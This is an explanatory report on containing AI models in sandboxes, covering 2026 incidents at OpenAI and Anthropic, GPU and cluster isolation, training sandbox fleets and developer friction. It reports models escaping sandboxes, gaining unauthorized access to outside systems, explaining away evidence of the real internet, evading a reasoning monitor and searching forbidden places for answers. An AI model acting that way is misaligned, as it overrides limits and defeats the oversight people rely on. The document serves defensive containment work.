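OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access before the incident, but they could contact services that did. A sandbox is offline only if no chain of permitted connections leads from it to the internet. A sandbox that can contact five internal services with internet access has five such chains, even if its own allowlist contains no outside address.

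OpenAI now forbids direct and indirect internet access for high-risk workloads. These workloads can use only a service that supplies stored copies of web content, and only for tasks that need it. Other research workloads may use that service to fetch live pages in cases OpenAI approves. Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the limits, and further controls are meant to keep a compromised workload from changing its network boundary. OpenAI also monitors approved connections for signs of intrusion, outgoing data and unusual traffic volumes.

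OpenAI's plan requires high-risk or untrusted code from a model to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. Network controls are applied separately at the sandbox and in the cluster's wider infrastructure, so a mistake in one set should not be enough to let the code escape. The plan also treats supporting services as part of the boundary, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing every service that these workloads can still contact. It also plans to isolate software that processes a model's output, since harmful output might compromise it.

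**Automated testing.** OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to look for flaws in software, supporting services and configurations, and to check regularly that the isolation still holds. Testing all of these matters because an attacker can combine weaknesses that look minor when separate teams test them one at a time.

**Monitoring.** OpenAI is adding sensors to its computers, setting a common minimum level of monitoring across research systems, and placing decoys that raise an alarm if anything interacts with them. It is also developing a way to stop all evaluations of a given type at once.

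Another kind of monitoring covers the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This is a version of the semantic tripwires that Babcock and colleagues wanted. If OpenAI's staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems.

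That estimate was made in hindsight, and other evidence is less encouraging. When Anthropic ran new chain-of-thought monitors on past incidents, they missed the most worrying one because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as only a simulation. A monitor that relies on what a model writes can share the model's mistakes. A firewall's rules apply whatever the model writes, which is a good reason to keep the firewall independent of the monitor.

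Most parts of OpenAI's plan are conventional, such as virtual machines, firewalls and intrusion detection, though the models that test the boundary and the monitors that read reasoning are newer. The early upgrades did not stop agents from leaving a sandbox again in September. An unnamed OpenAI employee had told Booth in July that the company always tried to patch such escapes but could not patch everything a creative AI might do.

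### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. The models had reached the internet without breaking out of their test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that built the tests, the environments had internet access that neither company knew about, and the models had been told in their prompts that they had none.

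Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved the same partner and another misconfiguration. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed these and found no other case as serious.

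The assessment also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks and tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

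The problem may have gone unnoticed because so few runs were affected. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so reading a thousand transcripts at random would have given roughly a 4% chance of finding one. Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of most evaluation transcripts, after the fact. A simple check before each test would probably have exposed the open connection at once, by having a program inside the sandbox try to reach an outside address.

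Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. The company's new rules apply to its own cybersecurity tests and to partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, a test has no internet access, and its only outside connection is to the model's API. The API keys stay outside the environment, and someone must verify the setup before every evaluation.

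Partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should confirm that each exercise can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible. Under the rules, the prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction is still valid if someone has misconfigured the network. The statement would then be false, and may lead a model to doubt that the systems it finds are real.

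Anthropic also built an automated classifier that monitors its internal tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. In a broader security effort that began in April, it had already set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and retired some shared internal services, but it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A later review found that models had also used misconfigurations in Anthropic's own sandboxes, though without compromising any system outside them.

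### Old code, new code and wrong settings

The proxy's code worked as designed in the Cowork leak, although Anthropic counts the leak as evidence for its rule about custom components. The design was at fault because it checked only the destination, a weakness much like one that Docker's documentation warns about in domain filters. Reusing what others had already learned about such filters could have helped, even if Anthropic had still written its own. An established proxy that can inspect requests might also have made the later repair easier, but someone would still have had to realize that the proxy needed to check the account as well as the destination.

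OpenAI's package server is the clearest evidence against choosing a sandbox component just because it is already available. Companies usually run package servers for their own programmers, whom they mostly trust. Storing files and fetching software from outside is convenient for those programmers, but risky when every user might be an attacker. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the models still found previously unknown flaws in the package service.

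Babcock and colleagues expected this sort of failure from unadapted tools. Adapting a package server could mean turning off everything except downloads, issuing separate credentials and cutting its internet connection. Writing a new component might also be justified, because a program that only hands out files from a fixed list can be very small. It would lack a long track record, but it would give an attacker far less to exploit.

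The misconfigured tests are weak evidence on whether to adapt an old sandbox or write a new one, because people can leave either connected to the internet. They do support reusing configurations. A shared configuration that blocks network access by default and checks itself before each run would suit evaluations that two companies set up together. Each company could then run the same check on the finished environment instead of relying on its own understanding of what the other had agreed to do.

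## Graphics processors and clusters of machines

A sandbox around an AI model must cover graphics processors (GPUs) and the cluster of machines that holds them, as well as network access. Babcock and colleagues predicted in 2017 that GPUs and clusters would be the two main difficulties, and wanted a prototype container to support at least some GPU and distributed computing. Companies now sell sandboxes with limited GPU support, at least for jobs on one machine. Clusters have proved harder to sandbox, and large AI developers have mostly avoided the problem by running the model on machines they trust and sandboxing only the code it writes.

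### What a GPU adds to the attack surface

A program uses a GPU through a driver, the software that controls a device for the operating system. Much of the driver runs inside the kernel with the kernel's full rights. The 2016 slides by Babcock and colleagues quote a former NVIDIA developer who estimated that a graphics driver had one to two million lines of code for handling the hardware, plus a million for each programming interface it supported. Some of that code runs outside the kernel with ordinary rights, so the estimate only roughly indicates how much of the driver is privileged. For comparison, KVM has about 120,000 lines.

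A GPU uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write the computer's main memory without the CPU having to copy the data. DMA bypasses the checks that keep ordinary programs out of each other's memory. An IOMMU, a hardware unit between the GPU and main memory, can restrict the GPU to certain addresses if configured to do so.

A graphics processor (GPU) has its own memory and built-in software, and their contents may remain after a job ends. The 2016 slides mention Jellyfish, malware that ran on a GPU and survived when the computer restarted. Deleting a sandbox therefore doesn't guarantee that the next job gets a clean device.

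There is plenty of evidence for these risks. NVIDIA announces driver vulnerabilities in fairly large batches every three to four months, according to gVisor's design document *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023). The research papers *PAGE404* (2026) and *GPUBreach* (2026) present attacks on GPUs' own protections.

### From a script to the device

Suppose an agent's script multiplies two large tables of numbers on an NVIDIA GPU:

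1. The script calls CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computing on its GPUs. The CUDA library runs inside the script's own process.
2. The library opens the driver's device files and sends requests to the driver through the ioctl system call, for example to reserve memory on the GPU.
3. The driver reserves the memory and makes some of it accessible to the script.
4. The script writes numbers and commands into memory that it shares with the GPU. The GPU fetches them and does the multiplication.
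5. The GPU writes the result back, and the script reads it.

A sandbox can check requests to the driver because they are system calls, but it can't check data and commands this way because they pass through shared memory without a system call. Copying everything through the sandbox for inspection would be slow and is sometimes impossible. For example, CUDA has a kind of memory whose contents move automatically between the processor and the GPU, and gVisor's developers found that they couldn't intercept the moves that the GPU starts.

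### Five ways to give a sandbox a GPU

| Method | What it protects | What stays exposed | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the host's GPU with a container | The host's files and network, through the container's usual rules | The whole driver | Very little |
| Filtering driver requests in gVisor | Most of the host's kernel, and driver functions that aren't on the list | The driver code behind permitted requests | Graphics, some GPU models and driver versions, fast links between machines |
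| Giving a whole GPU to a virtual machine | The host's kernel and its driver | The GPU's own software, and memory if the IOMMU fails | Sharing the GPU |
| Partitioning a GPU | Other jobs on the same GPU | The driver and some shared hardware | Part of the GPU's memory and speed |
| Confidential computing | The job's code and data, against the host | The host, which needs other protection from the job | Some CUDA features and debugging tools |

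The simplest method is to share the host's GPU with the sandbox. Under Docker's *GPU access* instructions, users install NVIDIA's driver and container toolkit on the host, then start the container with an option that names the GPUs. The program runs at close to full speed because it uses the host's driver directly, but it can also send that driver any request.

NVIDIA (2026) states that enabling a GPU in OpenShell, the agent sandbox that Airlock adapted, relaxes none of the sandbox's other rules. Landlock, seccomp and the network proxy all stay active. They still limit ordinary access to files and the network, but Landlock and seccomp run in the same kernel as the GPU driver. An attacker who took over the kernel through a driver flaw could switch both off.

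gVisor puts a filter in front of the driver. When the script sends a request, the Sentry copies the request and its parameters into its own memory, sends an equivalent request to the real driver and copies the answer back. It forwards only the kinds of request that gVisor's developers have explicitly programmed. In an early test, a minimal CUDA program needed 14 kinds of request to the main driver, although one of these covers a long list of further commands.

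Perot (2023) ran an unmodified image-generating model this way in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*. He expected little slowdown because such programs make few system calls and exchange most data with the GPU through shared memory, where gVisor adds no delay. gVisor's *TPU Support*, which covers a similar filter for Google's AI chips, also describes the effect on speed as negligible. Neither document gives a benchmark, but the explanation is convincing for programs that spend most of their time computing on the chip.

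Sandboxing can limit which GPU features a program can use. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documents a service that runs containers in gVisor or microVMs. According to the documentation, the service supports GPUs only in gVisor and only for CUDA programs, on certain GPU models and with two driver versions for each release of the service. Support for some of the newest GPUs is still in preview.

A virtual machine can instead take over a whole GPU, an arrangement called passthrough. The host gives up the device, and a driver inside the virtual machine operates it directly. A flaw in that driver then exposes the virtual machine's kernel, but the hypervisor still separates the virtual machine from the host's kernel. Docker offers passthrough for its agent sandboxes, but Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* calls the feature experimental. The feature works only on Linux computers with x86 processors,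 and only when nothing else is using the GPU.

Passthrough relies on the IOMMU to restrict the GPU to the guest's memory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a security experiment that kept all agent activity inside KVM virtual machines, some with a GPU. The researchers put each GPU in its own IOMMU group, separate from all other devices, but acknowledged that passthrough still weakened the isolation. They added that cloud companies avoid passthrough for untrusted programs. But according to gVisor's design document, Google's cloud uses passthrough to give virtual machines their GPUs, so the practice can't be very unusual.

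Passthrough also makes it harder for the host to return the GPU to a clean state before someone else uses it. A guest with administrator rights can operate the device in any way the hardware allows, whereas a program in gVisor can use only the driver functions on the list. For short jobs from many users, filtering may therefore be safer in this respect, even though a virtual machine protects the host's driver better.

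Several jobs can share one GPU by taking turns, but Google Cloud advises against this for sandboxed programs because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them from each other. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets programs run at the same time and protects their memory, but an error in one can still disrupt the others. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) isolates jobs more strongly by dividing the chip into instances, each with its own memory and computing units. Each job then gets only part of the chip, and a model won't fit if it needs more memory than one instance has.

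*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses MIG to test the speed of GPU code that its models write. Each test gets its own instance, so other tests don't distort the result. This requires weaker isolation than stopping two programs from communicating on purpose. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, cites earlier research that found isolation problems in MIG.

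Confidential computing encrypts a virtual machine's memory and its traffic with the GPU so the host's administrators can't read them. The threat model in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* treats the host as a possible attacker and trusts the virtual machine, which holds every right needed to configure the GPU. Containing an AI requires the opposite approach, treating the virtual machine as the possible attacker because the AI runs inside it. Confidential computing can still hide a company's model from a cloud provider, or protect the software that supervises an AI, as in Airlock.

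Confidential mode also interferes with inspection. In its Secure AI Operations Guide, NVIDIA warns that it blocks developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which shows what a GPU is doing over time. One confidential mode allows only a single GPU per virtual machine, and some CUDA functions don't work. These limits conflict with the 2016 requirement of accurate debugging, so a laboratory that wants to study its model would have to give up some protection or some visibility.

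### How far request filtering has come

gVisor's filter is close to the 2017 suggestion of validating and limiting requests to the GPU. Open-source drivers, which Babcock and colleagues had thought of modifying, helped indirectly. NVIDIA now publishes the source code of its Linux kernel driver, and gVisor's developers took the definitions for their filter from it.

gVisor's filter blocks whole functions that computing doesn't need, but it does less to validate the requests it allows. Those requests still go to the same driver, so a sandboxed program could exploit a flaw in the code that handles them. gVisor's developers considered checking parameters more strictly but saw two problems. NVIDIA had published too little about past vulnerabilities for them to work out how many the checks would have stopped, and adding restrictions after launch could break programs that people already used.

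A compromised Sentry would weaken the filter further. Seccomp can limit which kinds of request the Sentry sends, but it can't check details that the Sentry passes through memory. The filter also doesn't control the device's own access to memory. When a user asked in 2023 whether gVisor stops a program from misusing DMA on machines without an IOMMU, a developer replied that gVisor adds no hardware isolation beyond what NVIDIA's driver sets up (Liu and Ge, 2023).

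gVisor's filter on requests to the NVIDIA driver needs continuous updating. NVIDIA requires the driver's kernel part and its CUDA libraries to have matching versions, and it doesn't guarantee that the requests between them will stay the same from one version to the next. The filter therefore keeps a separate list of permitted requests for each driver version, according to gVisor's package documentation. When NVIDIA fixes a vulnerability in a new version, an operator can't safely install it until gVisor supports that version. An ordinary container avoids this delay but exposes the whole driver.

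Filtering has made GPUs usable in a sandbox without slowing them much, which Babcock and colleagues could not count on in 2017. It suits light containment, such as running an unfamiliar model from the internet. It leaves too much code exposed to be the only barrier against a system that is good at finding driver flaws. The proposed Guillotine hypervisor would instead sit between the model and its devices.

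### One job on thousands of GPUs

Large models need far more than one machine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a training run that kept 6,144 GPUs busy for most of 22 days. The job was a single program whose many parts constantly exchanged results.

The links between GPUs and between machines are hard to filter. NVIDIA's NVLink connects GPUs directly, and remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card write into another machine's memory without involving either machine's kernel for each message. This makes the links fast, but it also prevents a sandbox that checks system calls from inspecting the traffic. Google Cloud's gVisor service supports neither RDMA nor IMEX, an NVIDIA feature that lets GPUs in different machines share memory. An operator who wants gVisor to filter this traffic has to accept much slower communication, which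 would make large-scale training impractical.

Shared storage creates another path between machines. Reflection's run saved a 7.7-terabyte checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state, every 250 steps. After a failure, the whole job restarted from a checkpoint. If a compromised machine tampered with that checkpoint, the change could reach every other machine and persist after staff wiped them all. Google Cloud also warns that storage drivers run outside the sandbox and may have privileged access to the host, so a flaw in a driver can compromise the whole machine.

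The scheduler, the software that decides which machine runs which part of a job, also has to be trustworthy. Someone who controlled it could start a program outside the sandbox without having to break the sandbox. The scheduler also acts often. Reflection's run had 103 recoveries, about five a day, and replacement machines need the same restrictions as those they replace.

This is why Babcock and colleagues wanted a trusted enforcer on every machine. A rule that holds on 999 machines out of 1,000 still leaves one through which the AI could escape. If each machine had a one in 10,000 chance of starting without its enforcer, a cluster of 1,000 would have almost a 10% chance of containing at least one unprotected machine.

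Existing cluster software such as Kubernetes is a suitable starting point because it can run a copy of the same service on every machine. Reflection uses this feature to check hardware. If a machine fails a check, Kubernetes assigns it no new jobs, and after repair it must pass a test lasting at least two hours. The same arrangement could run an enforcer on every machine and prevent jobs from starting wherever the enforcer is missing. But Reflection's checks are meant to detect broken hardware, so a machine that an attacker has altered could pass them.

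Stopping such a job also wastes a lot of computing time. A typical restart took Reflection about an hour, including the time the job needed to get back to near full speed. On 6,144 GPUs, that is about 6,000 GPU-hours spent idle or at reduced speed. Babcock and colleagues feared that developers would ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to give false alarms, and losing this much computing time would make them more tempted to do so. A tripwire that isolates one suspicious machine would waste less, if the job can continue without that machine.

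### Network policies and separate networks

By default, any pod in a Kubernetes cluster can contact any other. A network policy restricts this by listing the pods, addresses and ports that a group of pods may connect to, and networking software on each machine enforces the list. Google Cloud recommends such a policy to block access to the metadata service, which gives programs information about their machine and project. A policy can also keep sandboxes from contacting each other, which helps meet the 2016 requirement of isolation between tests.

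Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) found in *Sandman* that six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access could all reach the internet, because only a modified version of their software installed the rules that enforce the label. The current version applies the label only if it has also installed those rules. An earlier set-up limited outgoing traffic but not incoming commands, so an unrelated program in the cluster could run commands inside a sandbox. Each sandbox now requires its own access token.

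Kernel-enforced policies don't cover RDMA or NVLink traffic, so operators need separate controls in the switches or network cards. They can also put an entire cluster on its own network, with firewalls on separate equipment. This barrier still works if an attacker takes over a machine's kernel. However, it does little to separate the machines inside the cluster, so an attacker who controls one can try to attack the others.

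The July incident at OpenAI involved the company's internal research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had to examine each kind of job in its research clusters before letting it resume, and in mid-August many were still waiting to move to more isolated environments. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. Some of that cost came from adding boundaries to a cluster already in use.

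### Sandbox fleets for training

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of sandboxes. A coding model tries each task many times, usually in a fresh sandbox, and tests of the finished code determine the reward. DeepSeek and Amazon have published detailed accounts of the systems they use for this.

| | DeepSeek's DSec | Amazon's Sandman |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes created | About 3 million a day in one unit of about 160 machines | 3.1 million in two weeks, for 122 training runs |
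| Most at one time | About 380,000 in that unit | 11,858 |
| Isolation | Containers inside virtual machines, Firecracker microVMs, full virtual machines, and reusable containers for very short tasks | Ordinary containers that share the host's kernel |
| Network limits | An allowlist for each sandbox, which can change during a task | Rules that block outgoing traffic, and a token for incoming commands |

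DSec can run about 2,400 sandboxes per machine because about 90% of them use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor time they requested. DeepSeek runs ordinary programming tasks in containers, but usually uses microVMs for security tasks and tasks in which the model operates a desktop.

The containers run inside QEMU virtual machines, so an attacker who breaks out of a container still has to break out of the virtual machine. But containers in the same virtual machine share a kernel, so a kernel crash ends all of them. Huang and colleagues report that agents have crashed kernels through ordinary mistakes. DeepSeek limits the damage by keeping different users' sandboxes apart, although this reduces the number that fit on a machine.

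DeepSeek made another compromise to save memory. Many microVMs use the same system files, so DeepSeek lets them share one copy in the host's memory, which lowered peak memory use by 40% in a test. No sandbox can change the shared copy, but a program can sometimes tell from shared memory which files another program has recently used. Two cooperating copies of a model might be able to exchange information that way, which matters more for containment tests than for routine training.

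The GPU servers sit on a separate network from the sandboxes. Commands and results can pass between them only through one group of gateway servers. This puts into practice the separation Babcock and colleagues wanted, except that DeepSeek trusts the GPU servers and treats only the model's code as untrusted.

Agents in DSec also looked for answers in places they weren't meant to look. DeepSeek responded by using AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts a program's access to files and internal communication channels even when the program runs as administrator. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these rules don't provide a general defence against destructive behaviour, such as triggering kernel bugs.

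Sandman has weaker isolation. Code from the model runs with administrator rights inside a container, without a seccomp filter, on a kernel shared with other jobs. Yan and colleagues explain that microVMs would need either whole physical machines or nested virtualization on their rented ones. gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that blocks outgoing traffic, and they haven't measured gVisor's overhead. They don't claim that Sandman would protect against a malicious program on the same machine.

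That may be acceptable for a model whose worst behavior is cheating on tests, but it is poorly suited to models that can find kernel flaws. Adding rules for incoming and outgoing traffic raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, so even fairly simple restrictions add a noticeable delay when a training run creates tens of thousands of sandboxes.

At this scale, operators can also lose track of sandboxes. In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes remained until a general clean-up at the end because the programs that requested them had stopped waiting. A forgotten sandbox wastes money and may contain a running program that nobody is monitoring. Sandman now remains responsible for deleting a sandbox after the request for it times out.

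Isolation can change the results of training too. When Yan and colleagues blocked outgoing traffic, 11 of 500 correct reference solutions got a different verdict. A model trained on those tasks without network access could therefore lose its reward for correct work. Before a training job, Amazon now checks that each task's reference solution passes and an empty answer fails under the same restrictions the job will use.

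Reflection started with gVisor alone but ran into compatibility problems, especially with tasks that needed several containers. It moved those tasks to Kata Containers, open-source software that runs containers in microVMs. The network rules stayed the same because a separate component enforces them for both kinds of sandbox. One Kubernetes cluster also couldn't create sandboxes fast enough, so Reflection spread them over many clusters. That solves the capacity problem, but its staff have more control systems to configure and protect.

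These fleets support the 2017 advice fairly strongly. The companies wrote new software to place, start and delete sandboxes, but they reused the parts that enforce isolation. DeepSeek also modified Docker itself to combine sets of files more quickly, which took only 30 lines of code.

### When only the agent's code is confined

If the model runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox avoids most of the GPU and cluster problems. Each sandbox then fits on one computer, and the sandboxes don't have to be connected to each other, even in a fleet of hundreds of thousands.

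Some tasks still need a GPU, such as writing faster GPU code. DeepSeek compiles that code on ordinary processors and sends only the finished program to a GPU container. This keeps the compiler and its many files away from the GPU and saves GPU time. However, the containers are reusable, and DeepSeek tries to clean them up between tasks but doesn't guarantee it. Huang and colleagues give this type of sandbox their lowest rating for isolation.

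Information must also return from the sandbox to the model's servers. The software that reads test results, extracts code changes or calculates rewards handles material that the model may have shaped, and a flaw in that software could let an attacker reach the training cluster. Amazon grades each code change in a separate sandbox, so anything the agent left running in the first one can't interfere with the tests.

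The model's computation remains outside these sandboxes, on machines with GPU drivers, fast links and shared storage. The model normally produces only text, which limits what it can do there directly. OpenAI also runs detectors on the model's internal activity for every token, or piece of text, that it processes, and more powerful automated investigators examine anything suspicious. The company estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computation being monitored. The detectors do part of what Babcock and colleagues assigned to an enforcer beside the AI on every machine, but they look for signs of dangerous behaviour and don't restrict what the model's process can reach.

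## What sandboxes cost developers

Developers have to work with a sandbox every day, even when it confines only the agent's code. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues warned that researchers might break containment that clashed with their tools or was too tedious to configure. They advised anyone building a containment system to find out which tools researchers use, test the system's compatibility with those tools, and give researchers prototypes to try.

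Companies that make coding agents now publish long lists of tools that fail in their sandboxes, with settings that get around each failure. Many of those settings give the agent more access.

### Ordinary tasks in a sandbox

Installing a package usually means contacting a new address and writing to a cache, a folder of downloaded or compiled files that may be outside the project. When Claude Code asks about a new address, the user can allow it for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude instead lists the addresses a command needs, a second model reviews the list and the command, and the permission ends when the command finishes. According to OpenAI, the cloud version of Codex installs the listed packages during a set-up phase with network access, then runs the agent offline by default. This is inconvenient if the agent needs a package that nobody listed.

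In the blog post *custom coding agent sandboxing with nono*, a developer complains that the agents' built-in rules "break often and are painful" to configure for each tool. Caches are one example, because the developer keeps those for the Go programming language in unusual folders. The developer chose one separate open-source tool, nono, to sandbox all the agents.

Virtual machines bring other difficulties. *SideKernel*, an October 2026 paper by Dimitrios Prasakis of the Georgia Institute of Technology, compared five virtual-machine sandboxes that can run coding agents on a Mac: Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox, Shuru, SmolVM and Prasakis's own SideKernel.

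A developer building a website usually starts a test server in the sandbox and opens the site in a browser on the host, so the sandbox has to forward a port to the host. With Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM, the developer must name the port before starting the sandbox, and must restart the sandbox if the project later needs another port. Docker Sandboxes can add a port while running, and SideKernel forwards new ports automatically.

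Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel share the current folder automatically, while the other three require the user to type its location on the host and in the sandbox. Microsandbox and SmolVM also don't preserve file permissions, so a script that runs on one side may not run on the other. In all five, a program in the sandbox got no signal when someone edited a shared file on the host. Many development servers rely on that signal to reload a page, so a developer might edit the page and still see the old version.

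A new virtual machine also lacks the developer's shell settings, tools and logins. All five sandboxes can keep packages and settings between restarts, but with Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM this takes extra steps. A process sandbox largely avoids the problem because it uses the programs already installed on the computer.

Sandboxes make debugging harder because a blocked operation can look like an ordinary fault. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a database driver, the driver may report "Could not resolve host", which would send most people to check their network. If someone kills a session on Linux at the wrong moment, empty read-only files can stay behind and stop later sessions from saving the user's permission choices. Some features help with diagnosis. Claude Code includes the blocked address in the command's result, and Codex users can run a single command in the sandbox and, on a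 Mac, log what the sandbox blocks.

Process sandboxes and containers can interfere with each other. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and a container may forbid the operations that a process sandbox needs to start. In an April 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained that the sandbox was unavailable in a development container unless they disabled security options. For Codex, OpenAI suggests relying on the container for isolation and giving the agent full access inside it. OpenAI limits this advice to trusted projects because a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

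Anthropic documents a fix for most failures in Claude Code's sandbox, but few of the fixes are free.

| Task that fails | Documented fix | What the fix allows |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in through a browser on a Mac | Permit Apple Events | Commands can start other applications outside the sandbox |
| Using GitHub's or Google Cloud's command-line tools on a Mac | Run the tool outside the sandbox | The user's full access, with the tool's stored credentials |
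| Git over SSH, an encrypted login method, on a Mac | Switch to HTTPS, or run Git's network commands outside | Nothing extra with HTTPS; otherwise connections to any address |
| Reaching a local server on a Mac | Permit local connections | Access to every service on the computer's local ports |
| Connecting to a database | Run the script outside | Full access for a script that Claude may be able to edit |
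| Running Docker | Run chosen Docker commands outside | Full access for those commands |
| Starting the sandbox inside a container | Use a weaker mode | Commands can see information about the container's other processes |
| Running Jest, a JavaScript test tool, with the file watcher Watchman | Turn Watchman off | Nothing extra |

### Commands that leave the sandbox

Several of these fixes rely on a list of excluded commands, which Claude Code runs outside the sandbox with no file or network limits. The usual permission rules still apply, so the user may have to approve each command. The main danger comes from commands that act on files in the project. Docker Compose, for example, starts containers from a configuration file in the project folder. If the user excludes it, Claude can edit that file inside the sandbox and then run Docker Compose on it outside. Excluding a script or programming-language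 interpreter creates the same risk.

Claude Code runs a line outside the sandbox only if every command on it matches the exception list and the line doesn't change folder or write its output to a file. This prevents an agent from attaching an unapproved command to an approved one. But an exception can work for one command and fail for a nearly identical one, which is tedious to track down.

Anthropic recommends granting access to one more folder or address, where that is enough, before excluding a command from the sandbox. OpenAI recommends rules that let particular commands run outside the sandbox, which it considers often better than expanding access broadly. These recommendations are compatible, because adding one folder grants less access than running a command outside the sandbox, which may in turn grant less than opening the network to every command.

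Babcock and colleagues imagined researchers breaking containment themselves, whereas here the vendor provides a way to run commands outside the sandbox. This is probably better, because a developer who can't exempt one command that fails in the sandbox may turn the sandbox off for all of them, while an official exception can be narrow and require approval. The defaults are harder to defend. Claude Code starts with the sandbox off and with fallback to the host allowed, and Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* documents nearly the same settings, with the same two defaults, for another coding agent.

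Companies can remove many of these choices. Claude Code's administrators can require the sandbox, forbid retries outside it and make Claude Code ignore exceptions in a project's own files. Administrators then have to add exceptions for approved tools centrally, so they take over some of the tedious configuration from developers. Developers can usually still run a command outside the sandbox by typing it themselves. OpenAI requires the sandbox for its own use of Codex, allows connections to expected addresses and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones.

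### The SideKernel survey

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis ran an online survey to learn what keeps people from using sandboxes. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents, and a third of those 68 worked in cybersecurity. Prasakis recruited respondents informally through a professional network, a start-up community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's course forum and Slack channels. Prasakis treats the results as anecdotal signals that don't generalize to other developers.

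Of the 68 agent users, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had stopped and 35 (51.5%) said they had never used one. Prasakis thinks the real share of sandbox users is probably much lower, because the sample leaned towards people who care about security. But the 38.2% may also be too low, because seven of the 35 who said they had never used a sandbox also said their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, 33 of the 68, or 49%, were using some kind of sandbox.

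The 33 current and former users could choose several difficulties from a list. Eight chose setting up their shell, tools and logins from scratch, eight chose ports and networking, and seven chose sharing files. Five chose the initial installation, and five chose the confusion of managing several sandboxes. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow. This fits Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, which describes Claude Code's overhead as minimal. These numbers are too small to rank the difficulties reliably. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty, but six of the seven former users said the security benefit had not been worth the effort.

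Difficulty was less of a factor for the 35 who had never used a sandbox. Twenty-one had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option, and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. The 2017 warning therefore fits people who gave up on sandboxes better than people who never tried one. Turning a sandbox on by default, as Codex does, would probably reach more of the second group than making it easier to install.

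### The 23 capability tests

Prasakis turned the three most common kinds of complaint into 23 tests: nine on sharing files, five on networking, and nine on setting up and keeping an environment. A sandbox passed a test if it had a documented, built-in way to do the task, however awkward. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel passed 19 tests each, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM passed 12 each.

Prasakis wrote SideKernel, chose the tests and scored them. The same survey guided both the tests and SideKernel's design. SideKernel's high score is therefore unsurprising. Fixed pass-or-fail criteria reduced the room for bias in the scoring but not in the choice of tests. At least one inconsistency favoured the competitors. The written definition of a file-sharing test rules out methods that need a command on the host, but three competitors passed it using such a command.

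Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel also differ in ways their equal scores don't show. Only SideKernel let users paste images into a Claude session, copy text out of one and reuse the host's Claude login. Docker Sandboxes had an egress allowlist, a log of the addresses contacted and a store for the user's other secrets, all of which SideKernel lacked. The total gives a working clipboard as much weight as an egress allowlist, so a buyer can't use it to judge which sandbox is safer. Nobody has yet done a formal security review of SideKernel.

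### What the prompt figures measure

Claude Code originally asked for approval before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them, an effect known as approval fatigue. Adding a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

The 93% figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. Most commands a coding agent tries to run are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve most of them. Neither figure measures how often people approve harmful commands, which is the important number for safety. The 84% counts only avoided interruptions. Fewer prompts should still help if the kernel now limits the commands that no longer need one and if people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The sandbox's design supports the first condition, but the second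 still needs testing.

Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to supervise the task as a whole rather than each step. This approach depends on users noticing when the agent goes off track. Anthropic expects that to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

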